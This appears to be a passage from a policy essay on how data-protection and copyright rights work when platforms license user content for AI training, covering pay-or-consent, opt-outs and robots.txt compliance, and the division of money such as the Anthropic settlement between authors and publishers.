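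Reddit received the money and paid none of it to the people who had written the posts. When it went public in March 2024, it let some active users and moderators buy shares at the offering price. The shares rose 48% on the first day, so those who could afford them made money, but Reddit was not paying them for their posts.

This is a nearly pure case of an absorbed right. People who write long posts hold the copyright in them, but the terms let Reddit sell licenses to use them. The amount at stake for each person was small. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million from these contracts in 2024 and had about 73 million daily users, so an equal split of all that revenue would have given each user about 91 cents. People who wrote thousands of detailed answers would have had a stronger claim to more.

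Users might have had even less control over their posts without Reddit's licence. In a 2025 lawsuit, Reddit accused the AI company Anthropic of taking its users' posts without permission. Reddit said its paying partners, by contrast, receive a notice when someone deletes a post. If those partners then remove the post, the contracts give users a protection that unlicensed copying does not, though a model already trained on the post may retain information from it.

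When Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users deleted their answers or replaced them with protests. Moderators restored the posts, and the site suspended at least one protester for a week. Users could not withdraw their work because the licence they had granted under the site's terms was irrevocable.

Stack Overflow had a reasonable argument for restoring the answers, because other programmers relied on them. The contributors had also published their work under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse it commercially if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Many had been happy to help strangers for free, but they objected to a company being paid for their help and doubted that a chatbot would credit them. OpenAI promised attribution, but the contributors could not make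 it a condition of the deal and received no money from it.

In the EU, a licence in a platform's terms of service covers only the copyright in users' posts. The platform also needs a legal basis under the GDPR to use any personal data in those posts, but that basis doesn't have to be consent. Meta, for example, relies on legitimate interest to train its models on Europeans' public posts.

### Paying to refuse

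Some websites let visitors refuse tracking only if they pay. In November 2023 Meta introduced this "pay or consent" model on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Users could either accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without adverts, which cost €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. Meta later charged extra for additional accounts, so someone who used both services on a phone could pay about €252 a year. By noyb's estimate, Meta earned only about €63 a year from an average European user.

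Under this model, users must pay the fee to refuse tracking. If a user would pay €40 a year to avoid tracking and the cheapest subscription costs about €120, she will accept tracking. The platform will record her agreement, but she would have preferred to refuse.

According to noyb, the head of Contentpass, a company that runs tracking-free subscriptions for websites, said that 99.9% of visitors accept tracking when the alternative costs €1.99 a month. Surveys that noyb cites found that 3% to 10% of people want personalised advertising. Some of those who don't want it may not care enough to spend €1.99, and some may dislike subscriptions of any kind. But the fee is so small that, for most of them, the effort of paying must also have played a part.

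The law is unsettled. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice said that a platform must let people refuse unnecessary data use and still offer them an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that large platforms will usually not obtain valid consent if the only alternative is to pay. It urged them to consider offering a free version without behavioural advertising, perhaps with adverts based on the subject of the page.

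The European Commission then acted under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for the model it used between March and November 2024, because users had no equivalent option that used less of their data. Meta had already changed the model in November 2024, cutting the price by about 40% and adding a free version with less personalised adverts, some of which users could not skip.

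The Commission continued to press Meta, and in December 2025 it announced that the company had agreed to a further change. From January 2026, European users would be able to choose, without paying, between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less data for adverts with more limited personalisation.

Meta's users are better off than before 2023, when the company did not ask for their consent to personalised advertising. No individual could have bargained for the free option, so this is a success for enforced rights. But enforcement was slow, and the free option arrived more than six years after noyb first complained about Meta's legal ground in May 2018.

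Smaller websites can still charge users who refuse cookies in many countries. The Board's opinion covers only large platforms, and Grossman and colleagues report that most national authorities accept such paywalls if the price is fair. Clarke and Mehrnezhad, however, say they breach UK law. The paywalls are rare but can affect people's privacy on other sites too. In the study by Rasaii and colleagues, 90 of the 5,915 sites where the software accepted cookies had paywalls, but these set more than 35% of the cookies that other sites later sent to trackers.

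### Payment for iris scans

World, formerly called Worldcoin, is a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scans people's irises so that they can prove online that they are human and not an AI system. In many countries, it has paid them in cryptocurrency for the scans.

When World launched widely in Kenya in July 2023, people queued for biometric scans in exchange for tokens worth about $50. The government suspended the scans within days, but about 350,000 Kenyans had reportedly signed up by then. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the project had not properly assessed the risks beforehand and that consent induced by cryptocurrency was not valid. It ordered the companies involved to delete the biometric data within seven days, under the data protection commissioner's supervision.

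Brazil's data protection authority reached a similar view in January 2025 and ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind the scanners, to stop paying for iris scans. It reasoned that the money could interfere with a free decision, especially for people in need. It was also concerned that people could not have their data deleted after withdrawing consent. The authority later threatened a daily fine of 50,000 reais if the payments resumed, but it did not ban unpaid scans.

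The Kenyan and Brazilian decisions are harder to justify if the test is whether refusing leaves someone worse off. A person who declines the scan is as well off as before and misses only an incentive, like the fashion retailer's customer in the European Data Protection Board's example. Under these decisions, an incentive counts as pressure when the recipient needs it badly enough.

The rulings also have a disadvantage for the people they protect. Suppose someone would accept $30 for a scan and World offers her $50. By her own estimate, a ban on payment leaves her $20 worse off. She would at least have been paid, unlike Reddit's users. The strongest reason to overrule her is that she may not be able to judge the risk. She can replace a stolen password but not her irises, and what a scan can reveal may depend on technology that nobody has built yet. A ban also prevents a company from collecting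 most of its data wherever people will accept the least for it.

Brazil's order removing the payment protects people who have not yet been scanned but does not address data already collected. Kenya's order covered people who had already agreed, and the civil society groups that brought the case obtained it for all of them at once.

### Software that refuses for the user

If people don't have time to read terms, software could do it for them. Pasquale and Carter imagine an AI agent that briefly interviews its user about her privacy preferences, then reads each company's terms and rejects those she would dislike. The technology is plausible. CLAUDETTE, an older system that researchers trained on only 50 consumer contracts, detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses, and newer language models can follow instructions in ordinary English.

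Agents could also restore the protection that careful readers are supposed to provide. In the invented example, the platform kept its clause because only two users in 1,000 read it. If 100 in 1,000 had agents that would have them leave over the clause, the platform would lose €2,000 from their departure and earn only €900 from the clause, so it would drop the clause for everyone. But this works only if users would let their agents take them off the platform. An agent can tell someone that Facebook's terms are bad, but that doesn't make it easier for her to leave her friends there.

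Pasquale and Carter therefore expect agents to need support from the law. They assume that courts or legislators have first stopped enforcing long terms that nobody reads, so that a user who refuses an extra clause still has a basic contract. They would also bar companies from cutting off existing customers who reject new terms. Without such rules, a company can respond to the agent's refusal by closing the account.

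The agent may not serve its user's interests. Companies that want data could build free agents that play down the risks or collect data themselves, and app stores could rank those above stricter ones. Pasquale and Carter suggest licensing agents, requiring them by law to put their users' interests first, or having the government supply them. Each of these would need a regulator to check the software, because a user who relies on an agent to avoid reading terms is unlikely to notice when it accepts bad ones.

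Even a loyal agent could sell data too cheaply. A bank might offer each customer a small discount for permission to track her other apps, and an agent that considered only her interests might accept. If millions of customers agreed, their combined data could be worth far more than all the discounts. Pasquale and Carter propose that companies should have to pay people about two-thirds of what their data is worth, though they admit that its value is hard to establish. Two-thirds of Reddit's expected licensing income for 2024 would have been about 60 cents for each daily user. A bank that had to pay more for data could also recover the money by raising its fees, much as a publisher can cut an author's advance.

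## Whether opt-outs from AI training reach the people they protect

Under an opt-out rule, someone who wants to keep her work out of AI training must learn that she can refuse, find the form or setting, and be able to use it. The developer must then receive her refusal and obey it. If the developer has already trained on her work, a refusal may come too late.

Losses at each step of an opt-out add up. Of 1,000 people who would rather keep their posts out of a model, the opt-out would protect 315 if 70% heard about the developer's plans, half of those managed to object, and the developer honoured 90% of the objections. The other 685 would be no better off than without it.

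### Learning about the choice

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts, comments and photos of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, including old ones. It had planned to start in June 2024 but postponed after regulators and consumer groups raised concerns. Under the new plan it notified users by email or in the app, and they had about six weeks to object before training began on 27 May.

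The campaign group noyb (2025), which opposes Meta's plans to train AI on user data, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. The survey found that 73% had heard of the plans, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among respondents aged 16 to 30, just 21% remembered Meta telling them. Many people probably heard about the plans from the news or from friends, and a less famous company could not count on the same publicity.

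In the noyb survey, only 7% of respondents said they wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. The survey shows that over a quarter of users could not have made a choice. It does not show how many people the opt-out protected, because some of the other 93% may not have cared enough to object, and noyb did not report how many had objected.

Artists with their own websites can refuse in a different way, with a text file called robots.txt. In it, they can list the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, should avoid. By adding two lines, they can ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, to stay away from the whole site.

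Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 artists, most of whom earned money from their art, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of those artists said they would probably use it. The researchers recruited through artists' networks, and 83% of the participants had already done something in response to AI art, so artists in general may be even less likely to have heard of robots.txt.

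### Finding it and being able to use it

Meta's objection form was fairly easy to use. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) explained that users could object in the app or online without giving a reason, and Meta would confirm the objection. These terms are more generous than the GDPR's ordinary right to object. Regulators deserve some credit, since the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Meta made its notices clearer and its forms easier to use while the authorities were reviewing its plans.

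A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's AI training before it began. The court refused on 23 May 2025, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interest without users' consent. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the judges saw no equally effective but less intrusive way for Meta to reach its goal, and took into account that users could object. The law firm Freshfields (2025) adds that the court found no relevant technical hurdles and thought an average user could object easily.

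The judges examined the case only briefly because the proceedings were urgent, and a full trial could still end differently. They also had to predict how the opt-out would work. noyb's survey, which found that few users remembered the notice, was published in August, too late for the court to consider.

The form did not cover everything. The Hamburg authority said users could not object to training on their conversations with Meta's chatbot. If a friend posted a photo of someone who had objected, Meta could still use it unless the friend objected too. People without a Meta account could object to the use of data about them from elsewhere, but they had to supply more details and supporting documents.

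Even so, Europeans had a choice that Americans lacked. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Cole (2026) reported that the option appeared in her Instagram settings when she made her connection appear to come from London, but not when she browsed from the United States. Even with the London connection, the form rejected her American account.

Many artists cannot edit their robots.txt file because the company that hosts their website controls it. Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that over 78% used one of eight hosting services. Four of those services gave artists no way to change the file, and two others let them block only search engines. The results on four of the eight were as follows:

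| Hosting service | What the artist can do | Share of sites refusing AI crawlers |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonmade | Nothing, but the host refuses for everyone | 100% |
| Squarespace | Press a button to refuse | 17% |
| Wix (paid version) | Edit the file directly | 0% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | 0% |

Carbonmade, which hosted about 18 of the sites, refused AI crawlers by default, so its customers had this protection without having to know that robots.txt existed. Squarespace let artists opt out with a single button, but only 49 of its 293 artists had done so. The difference between hosts suggests that the default setting matters more than how easy it is to change. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, did not refuse any AI crawlers on its artists' behalf, although its terms say it does not license their work for generative AI training.

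An artist who has opted out of AI training through robots.txt may unknowingly permit it in a contract. In October 2026 Meta published new terms for business accounts that let it crawl any website associated with the account. Heer (2026), in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way to avoid the terms except by deleting the account. An illustrator who sells prints through Instagram could therefore have had to delete the account she uses to reach customers in order to keep her opt-out.

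Meta's clause on crawling business websites expressly included AI training, although Meta said it was about product data (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI*). After a backlash, Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November and deleted the word "train". By 5 November it had put the terms on hold (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause*). Individual business owners had no opt-out, so their public complaints probably did more for them than any setting could have.

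### Whether crawlers see the refusal and obey it

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so if a fan reposts an illustration elsewhere, the artist's file has no effect on crawlers that find the copy. The file also has to name the right crawlers. An artist who disallows only GPTBot still allows the crawler of Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages many AI developers use.

Opting out can also lose a site visitors. *terms.txt* (2026) cites the internet company Cloudflare's view that a small site must choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) describes a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A large publisher may be able to absorb that loss or negotiate a licence to make up for it, but a freelance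 illustrator who depends on strangers finding her portfolio is less able to refuse.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers comply with robots.txt by setting up two websites whose files disallowed them and recording visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven complied, including the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data. ByteDance's crawler read the file but did not comply.

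Compliance was much worse among tools that fetch a page because a chatbot user has asked about it. The researchers tested 23 such tools that outside companies had built for ChatGPT's app store, and 20 never checked the file. ChatGPT's own page fetcher complied when the researchers triggered it in November 2024. In December 2025, however, OpenAI removed the promise of compliance from its documentation, where it now says that the rules may not apply when a person has requested the page.

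More recent figures come from TollBit, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it monitors AI traffic and sells content licences. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. According to PPC Land, TollBit also found that about 15% of page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026, and that ChatGPT's fetcher did so on nearly half of the sites that had named it.

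TollBit's 2026 figures do not cover training crawlers, so they don't contradict the earlier test. An artist who disallows GPTBot in her robots.txt file has good reason to expect OpenAI to stop collecting her pages for training. But ChatGPT may open one of those pages to answer a user's question, and the user may never visit her site.

Website owners can rely less on crawlers complying with opt-outs if they use a service that blocks crawlers from loading the page. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of web domains, offers this. Since 15 September 2026 it has blocked training crawlers by default for new customers, but only on pages with adverts. This default suits news publishers better than artists, whose portfolios may have no adverts.

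Publishers can also lift an opt-out without asking the people who wrote the material. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular websites lifted their restrictions on GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which publishes The New Yorker, and the company that runs Stack Overflow. On these sites, the publisher decided for its writers when to opt out and when to stop.

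### Data that a developer has already used

Opting out late cannot undo earlier training. The Hamburg authority said that current technology cannot remove the influence of a person's data from a trained model. An objection to Meta therefore affects only later training.

It is less clear whether an objection made after 26 May 2025 protects older posts. RPTU's *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a German university's guide for users, cites consumer advisers who say a late objection protects only posts published afterwards. The Hamburg authority's advice is more favourable: it says the objection applies to future training and does not exclude older posts. On either reading, a user who missed the notice and learned of the plan in June had permanently lost part of her choice.

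A change to robots.txt has the same limit, because it does not affect the copies crawlers have already taken. The artists who learned about the file from Liu and colleagues' survey could protect their future work, but crawlers had been free to collect their existing work for years.

### The copyright opt-out in court

Ignoring robots.txt may have legal consequences in the EU, where rightholders can opt out of text and data mining with a machine-readable reservation. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice under the Act commits signatories to following robots.txt, but Meta refused to sign it.

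The legal effect of an opt-out can depend on its form. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures in compiling a dataset for AI training. The picture came from a photo agency's website, whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated collection. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against him, partly on the ground that software could not reliably interpret such wording in 2021, when LAION collected the picture. Kneschke depended on the agency to express the refusal properly, as an artist on ArtStation depends on her host.

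The EU's Court of Justice has not yet settled whether the mining rule covers AI training. Its first case on generative AI is a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over the Gemini chatbot. One of the Court's advisers gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed the questions anyway, and his analysis favours applying the mining rule to training.

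If the Court agrees, the opt-out will become the main way for European authors and publishers to refuse AI training on their work. The case also shows that the opt-out is hard to enforce. A rightholder usually cannot see what a developer trained on, so she may not know whether the developer ignored her refusal, and would struggle to prove in court that it did.

The UK government proposed a similar rule in December 2024, which would have let developers train on copyrighted works unless the rightholder opted out. Only 3% of respondents to the consultation's online survey supported this option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Creative workers had a strong incentive to respond, so the figures do not measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

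### One signal for every company

Advertising has had opt-outs for longer, and its record suggests that people use them far more when one action covers every company. The American industry's AdChoices programme required users to click a small icon and then work through an opt-out page. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that people who had opted out this way accounted for only 0.23% of American advert views.

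Do Not Track, by contrast, was a single browser setting that sent every website a request not to track the user. In a survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, 23% of American adults said they had switched it on. The two percentages measure different things, and people may misremember their settings, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it. Yet the setting protected hardly anyone, because no law required websites to obey it and most ignored it. The group developing it as a web standard gave up in 2019.

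Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California, where websites must treat the signal as a request not to sell or share the user's data. This has helped little so far, partly because, as Aziz and Wilson found, most advertisers never receive the user's choice. Yu and colleagues note that few people have adopted the signal. Of the ten countries they studied, Australia and the United States (measured from California), which both rely on opt-outs, had the most tracking. From January 2027 California will require browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal, which should increase its use but will not make advertisers pass it on.

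California also lets residents send one deletion request to all of its more than 500 registered data brokers (companies that trade in data about people they have no direct dealings with). The service opened in January 2026, and over 100,000 people, about 0.3% of the state's population, signed up in the first month. Brokers did not have to start processing the requests until August, so it is too early to tell how much data they have deleted.

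The most successful opt-out is the American Do Not Call Registry. People have put more than 250 million phone numbers on it, and most companies that sell by phone must check it before calling. Fraudsters ignore the registry, but a household that gets an illegal sales call at least knows about it and can complain. An artist whose picture enters a training set against her wishes gets no such notice.

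A central signal for AI training could therefore help with the early steps, because each person would have to learn about only one setting and use it once. Unlike robots.txt, it would have to cover copies of a work on other people's websites, and the law would have to require developers to check it and show what they trained on. It still would not protect people who never hear about it. Carbonmade's approach, which is to refuse AI training unless the artist decides otherwise, works better for them.

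### The EU's plans for objections and signals

The EU is considering whether to make legitimate interest an explicit legal basis for AI training. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, supported this in its position of 21 October 2026 on the Digital Omnibus. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), people could object to any use of their data in AI, whatever legal basis the developer relied on.

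Cornelißen describes this as the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR. The ordinary version of that right requires a personal reason. If the Council means that version, its text would protect people less than the unconditional right the European Commission proposed. Meta could then require a reason on a form where giving one is currently optional.

The Council would also narrow the right indirectly. It would keep the definition of personal data but add a rule on pseudonymised data (data without names and other direct identifiers) that would restore part of the exemption the Commission proposed for recipients that cannot identify anyone. A developer that bought pseudonymised chat logs might therefore have no duty to let the people who wrote them object, and those people would be unlikely to learn of the sale.

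The member states rejected the Commission's plan to let Europeans refuse online tracking on all websites with a single browser setting, which websites would have been legally required to respect. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the setting, which would not have covered AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany and France opposed the plan because they feared it would harm European businesses. The Council would instead require cookie banners to let people refuse with one click, and stop sites from asking again for four months.

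None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then agree a final text with the Council. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's version, any part of which could still change in the negotiations.

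## Who is paid when AI training needs permission

If AI developers need permission to train on a work, whoever can give that permission can also charge for it. For a book, the contract between author and publisher usually determines who can give it. Some contracts transfer the whole copyright to the publisher, while others grant only certain rights, such as printing and selling copies. If Doctorow is right that new rights pass to the stronger party, authors would probably get little of the money under either kind of contract.

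US courts have not settled whether training requires permission. Some AI companies have paid anyway, probably to reduce their legal risk and to get clean copies of the text.

### Academic publishing

Academic authors often transfer their copyright or grant rights broad enough to have much the same effect. In a statement quoted by Digital Scholarship, the Authors Alliance, an American non-profit, says that many publishers can therefore license AI training without asking authors.

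Taylor & Francis licensed its authors' work for AI training in 2024. Its parent company, Informa, announced a deal with Microsoft in May, and by July it expected about $75 million from AI deals that year. Some authors complained that they had learned of the Microsoft deal only from the news and had no chance to opt out. The publisher said it would pay royalties in line with their contracts.

Wiley, another large academic publisher, earned $23 million from one AI deal in its 2024 financial year and expected $21 million from a second. It told The Bookseller, a trade magazine, that authors could not opt out and that it would pay them under their contracts. Neither company published how much a typical author received.

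Authors can receive very little when they are paid under their contracts. Journal authors normally get no royalties, so they may get nothing from a licence either. Book authors often get around 10% of sales. If Wiley applied that rate to its $44 million, its authors would share $4.4 million and the company would keep $39.6 million. Some contracts set a higher rate for licensing income, so the authors' actual share could be larger.

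These authors probably ended up slightly better off than if AI companies had needed no permission, but they could not refuse. The publisher controls their training right and probably gets most of the money, so it is an absorbed right.

Other academic publishers did consult their authors. Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in. Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors in 2025 that it would license their books unless they objected, and it expected to pay each of them less than $100 per licence. These presses may have lacked the rights to license the books without consulting their authors, or they may have wanted to keep their authors' goodwill.

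People who are asked for permission may not know enough to decide. In *AI and copyright*, Horten (2025) describes a publisher's invitation to opt in to AI licensing for her academic book. She wanted the book included, partly so that new researchers would find it, but she had too little information about the possible deals to tell whether she would get a good one.

### The HarperCollins offer

Writers of trade books, which are books for general readers, usually keep their copyright and license the work to a publisher. The Authors Guild, a professional association for American writers, says that standard trade contracts do not cover AI training, so the author keeps that right. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman reported that the five biggest publishers had so far acted as if they agreed.

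In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some of its authors for permission to license selected older titles for AI training. An AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, would pay $5,000 to train on a book for three years, split equally between the author and HarperCollins. Authors could accept or decline the offer but could not negotiate.

An author who declined did not get the $2,500, but her book stayed in print and she kept her royalties. She was in a much better position than the warehouse worker. HarperCollins had already published these books, so it could not refuse to publish them until their authors agreed.

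On Pluralistic, Doctorow called the payment a "nonnegotiable pittance", but authors still got a larger share than his theory suggests. The author in the earlier invented example could expect only 10% of the training money if she could sign the right over, whereas HarperCollins offered half. It may have done so because trade publishers and authors often split income from other licences equally. The company also needed many authors to agree, and some of them disliked AI.

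Friedman reports that the Guild considers 75% to 85% a fair share for the author, which would have been $3,750 to $4,250 of the $5,000. The publisher would keep 15% to 25%, compared with the 15% a literary agent usually charges for selling a book. The comparison is reasonable if the right belongs to the author, because the publisher is then selling it on her behalf.

Authors did not get that share through a veto alone. Microsoft and HarperCollins could each do without any one book, so an author who held out for $4,000 would have been left out of the deal.

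Doctorow expected publishers to make authors sign away the training right in future contracts. Horten's invitation came a year after the HarperCollins offer, so at least one publisher was still asking authors for permission to use existing books. That is weak evidence about new contracts, where the publisher has more leverage because it has not yet agreed to publish the book.

### The Anthropic settlement

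The largest sum so far comes from a lawsuit over piracy. In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which under US copyright law requires neither permission nor payment. But he found that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

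The settlement therefore shows how authors and publishers divide money from an AI company, but not what a training licence is worth. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy a used copy of a book, scan it and pay the author nothing. The Next Web's *Authors say publishers want a cut of Anthropic’s payout, the NYT reports* reports that AI firms have started buying old books for this reason. If higher courts agree with Alsup, developers will have a cheap alternative to licensing, and authors and publishers will have less bargaining power.

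Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement in July 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she noted that authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, or 91.3%. Only 350 valid opt-out requests arrived in time, covering 1,802 books. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 per book, which is four times the $750 that US courts most commonly award for infringement but far below the legal maximum of $150,000.

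After the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, about $1.38 billion remained, or $3,127 for each claimed book, according to a calculation in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Several people and law firms appealed in August, some of them only over fees, but payments have begun. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* put the first instalment at $2,203.56 per book, to be sent in the week of 23 November. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November and owes the rest within 30 days of that date.

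Books qualified only if someone had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Horten's book was in the pirate libraries but had no US registration, so she expected to get nothing. Some American authors missed out because their publishers had not registered their books as promised. Macmillan has offered to pay its affected authors what they lost, and the Authors Guild (2026) has asked other publishers to do the same.

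### How authors and publishers divide the money

Publishers share in the settlement because US law treats a publisher with an exclusive licence as the legal owner of the licensed rights. An author who still earns royalties counts as a "beneficial" owner, and both kinds of owner belong to the class that the lawsuit represents.

For trade and university press books, the default is an equal split between the author and publisher, or about $1,564 each. A working group advised by the Authors Guild and publishers set this default for all such books, rather than negotiating title by title. It followed a common contract clause that divides money from copyright lawsuits equally. An author whose contract has ended can usually claim the full amount.

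Authors complained anyway, and Writer Beware called the benefit to publishers "lopsided". Bloomsbury has 14,087 books in the settlement and could receive about $21 million, but its authors would together get the same amount. The company's total is large because it publishes thousands of authors, not because it takes a larger share of the money for each book.

Educational books have no default split, so their authors' shares depend on individual contracts. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, said textbook authors get as little as 10% to 15%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) cites authors' reports that Wiley and Pearson were claiming 75% to 90%. An author with a 10% share gets $313 instead of $1,564, though Anthropic pirated the book in the same way.

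Amy Lupold Bair, who writes guides to blogging and family life online, complained that her publisher wanted to give her 10%. She did not name the publisher, but Wiley published two of her books in its *For Dummies* series. Wiley said it followed individual contracts for educational titles but did not say whether the series counted as educational. The classification could be worth about $1,250 per book to her.

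Some publishers also claimed money for books they no longer controlled. The mystery writer April Henry found HarperCollins listed as part-owner of her first novel, although she had regained the rights in 2007. She uploaded a letter proving this, and the website assigned her the full payment. Another author told Writer Beware that publishers had claimed 16 books whose rights had already returned to the author.

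Most of these claims were probably mistakes. HarperCollins and Kensington corrected theirs within days of the complaints, and several publishers that had claimed 100% of in-print books said they had meant to choose the default. Rasenberger blamed poor records and said she did not see "a grab by the publishers". The errors still support the Authors Alliance's doubts that large publishers hold and can document all the rights they sell to AI companies in bulk.

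Even an honest mistake takes the author time to correct, because she has to check the claim, find a contract or letter that may be decades old, and upload it. Writer Beware reported in November that some corrections did not seem to register, because staff had to review each one by hand. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, a court-appointed Special Master decides it as arbitrator, and neither side can appeal.

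The procedure also pressures authors to give in. The administrators hold back payment for a disputed book, and waiting is harder for a writer who needs the money than for a large company. Sage, an academic publisher, wrote to its authors that it believed their share was 10% and that claiming a different share could delay payment. The Textbook & Academic Authors Association asked the court to intervene. It withdrew the request after Sage agreed to send a correction, according to Publishers Weekly. An individual author could have disputed the figure, but the association got a new email sent to all the authors.

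An author who refuses to share the proceeds with a publisher can opt out and sue alone. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* describes one such author, Daniel Gilbert, who wants to keep Wiley from taking any of the money. He could win far more than the settlement pays, but he could also lose and get nothing.

Most authors in the settlement have gained. Without an enforceable copyright they would have received nothing, whereas an author with one ordinary trade book gets about $1,564. Henry, who has 22 books on the list, expected around $25,000 in total. The publishers could not have lowered the advances on these books to offset the payments, because they had agreed to them years earlier.

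### The publishers' costs

Publishers reply that they have earned a share. They edited and marketed the books, and they now find AI buyers, negotiate contracts, prepare files and pursue companies that infringe. An individual author could hardly do this, since Microsoft is unlikely to negotiate over one backlist title. Publishers also pay for lawsuits that may fail. In France, their trade association is suing Meta over the use of books to train its models.

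This is a good reason for publishers to get a share, but it does not justify any particular percentage. Horten points out that print royalties reflect the cost of producing and distributing copies, which a publisher does not pay when it licenses a text for AI. Negotiating one contract for thousands of books also costs little per book. The argument for a publisher's share is strongest for textbooks, if the publisher planned the book, hired the author and paid for illustrations and testing.

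Litigation costs explain little about the split between authors and publishers in the Anthropic case. Authors brought the lawsuit, and the fund paid the lawyers and administrators before the rest was divided. These costs came to about $278 per claimed book, and authors and publishers with equal shares bore them equally. More than 170 publishers helped reach authors by supplying contact details. Publishers also had their own lawyers, who are now appealing the judge's decision to exclude them from the fees.

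### Musicians and journalists

Under a traditional recording contract, the record label owns the recordings and can license them. The labels nevertheless promised artists a choice over AI. In October 2025 Universal Music Group settled its lawsuit against Udio, whose software generates songs, and the two companies announced a licensed service. They said artists could decide whether to take part and would earn money both from training and from the songs users made.

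Warner Music made deals with Udio and its rival Suno the following month. Warner promised artists and songwriters control over whether new AI-generated music used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions. That list did not include training on their recordings, so an artist could refuse to let users imitate her voice, but Suno could still train on her albums.

The companies did not publish the artists' percentage. Irving Azoff, a veteran manager who founded the Music Artists Coalition, feared that artists would end up "on the sidelines with scraps". How much artists receive depends largely on how the labels account for the money. A label usually keeps an artist's royalties until they have covered her advance and recording costs. If she still owes $50,000 and her share of an AI deal is $2,000, the label can reduce the debt to $48,000 and pay her nothing.

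Labels can agree to pay such money out directly. When Taylor Swift signed with Universal in 2018, she asked it to share the proceeds of any sale of its Spotify stock with all its artists, including those who still owed money. Universal agreed, which helped artists who had almost no bargaining power. Swift had more than most musicians because other labels also wanted to sign her.

Staff journalists usually have the weakest claim under copyright. US law treats their employer as the author of what they write at work. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. The company did not announce any share for its reporters.

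The French newspaper Le Monde also signed with OpenAI in 2024, but it passes 25% of its AI licensing revenue on to its journalists. French law already entitled journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share when online platforms pay publishers for news, and Le Monde had agreed on a percentage with its unions. Le Monde has not published the value of the OpenAI deal, so outsiders cannot work out how much each journalist receives.

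### What best explains the creators' share

| Case | Who controls the right by default | Could creators refuse? | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis, Wiley | Publisher | No | Set by contract, not published |
| HarperCollins, 2024 | Author | Yes | 50% |
| Anthropic settlement, trade books | Author and publisher | Yes, by opting out | 50% |
| Anthropic settlement, educational books | Depends on the contract | Yes, by opting out | Often 10% to 25% |
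| Universal and Warner | Label | Partly | Not published |
| Le Monde | Publisher | No | 25% |
| News Corp | Publisher | No | None announced |

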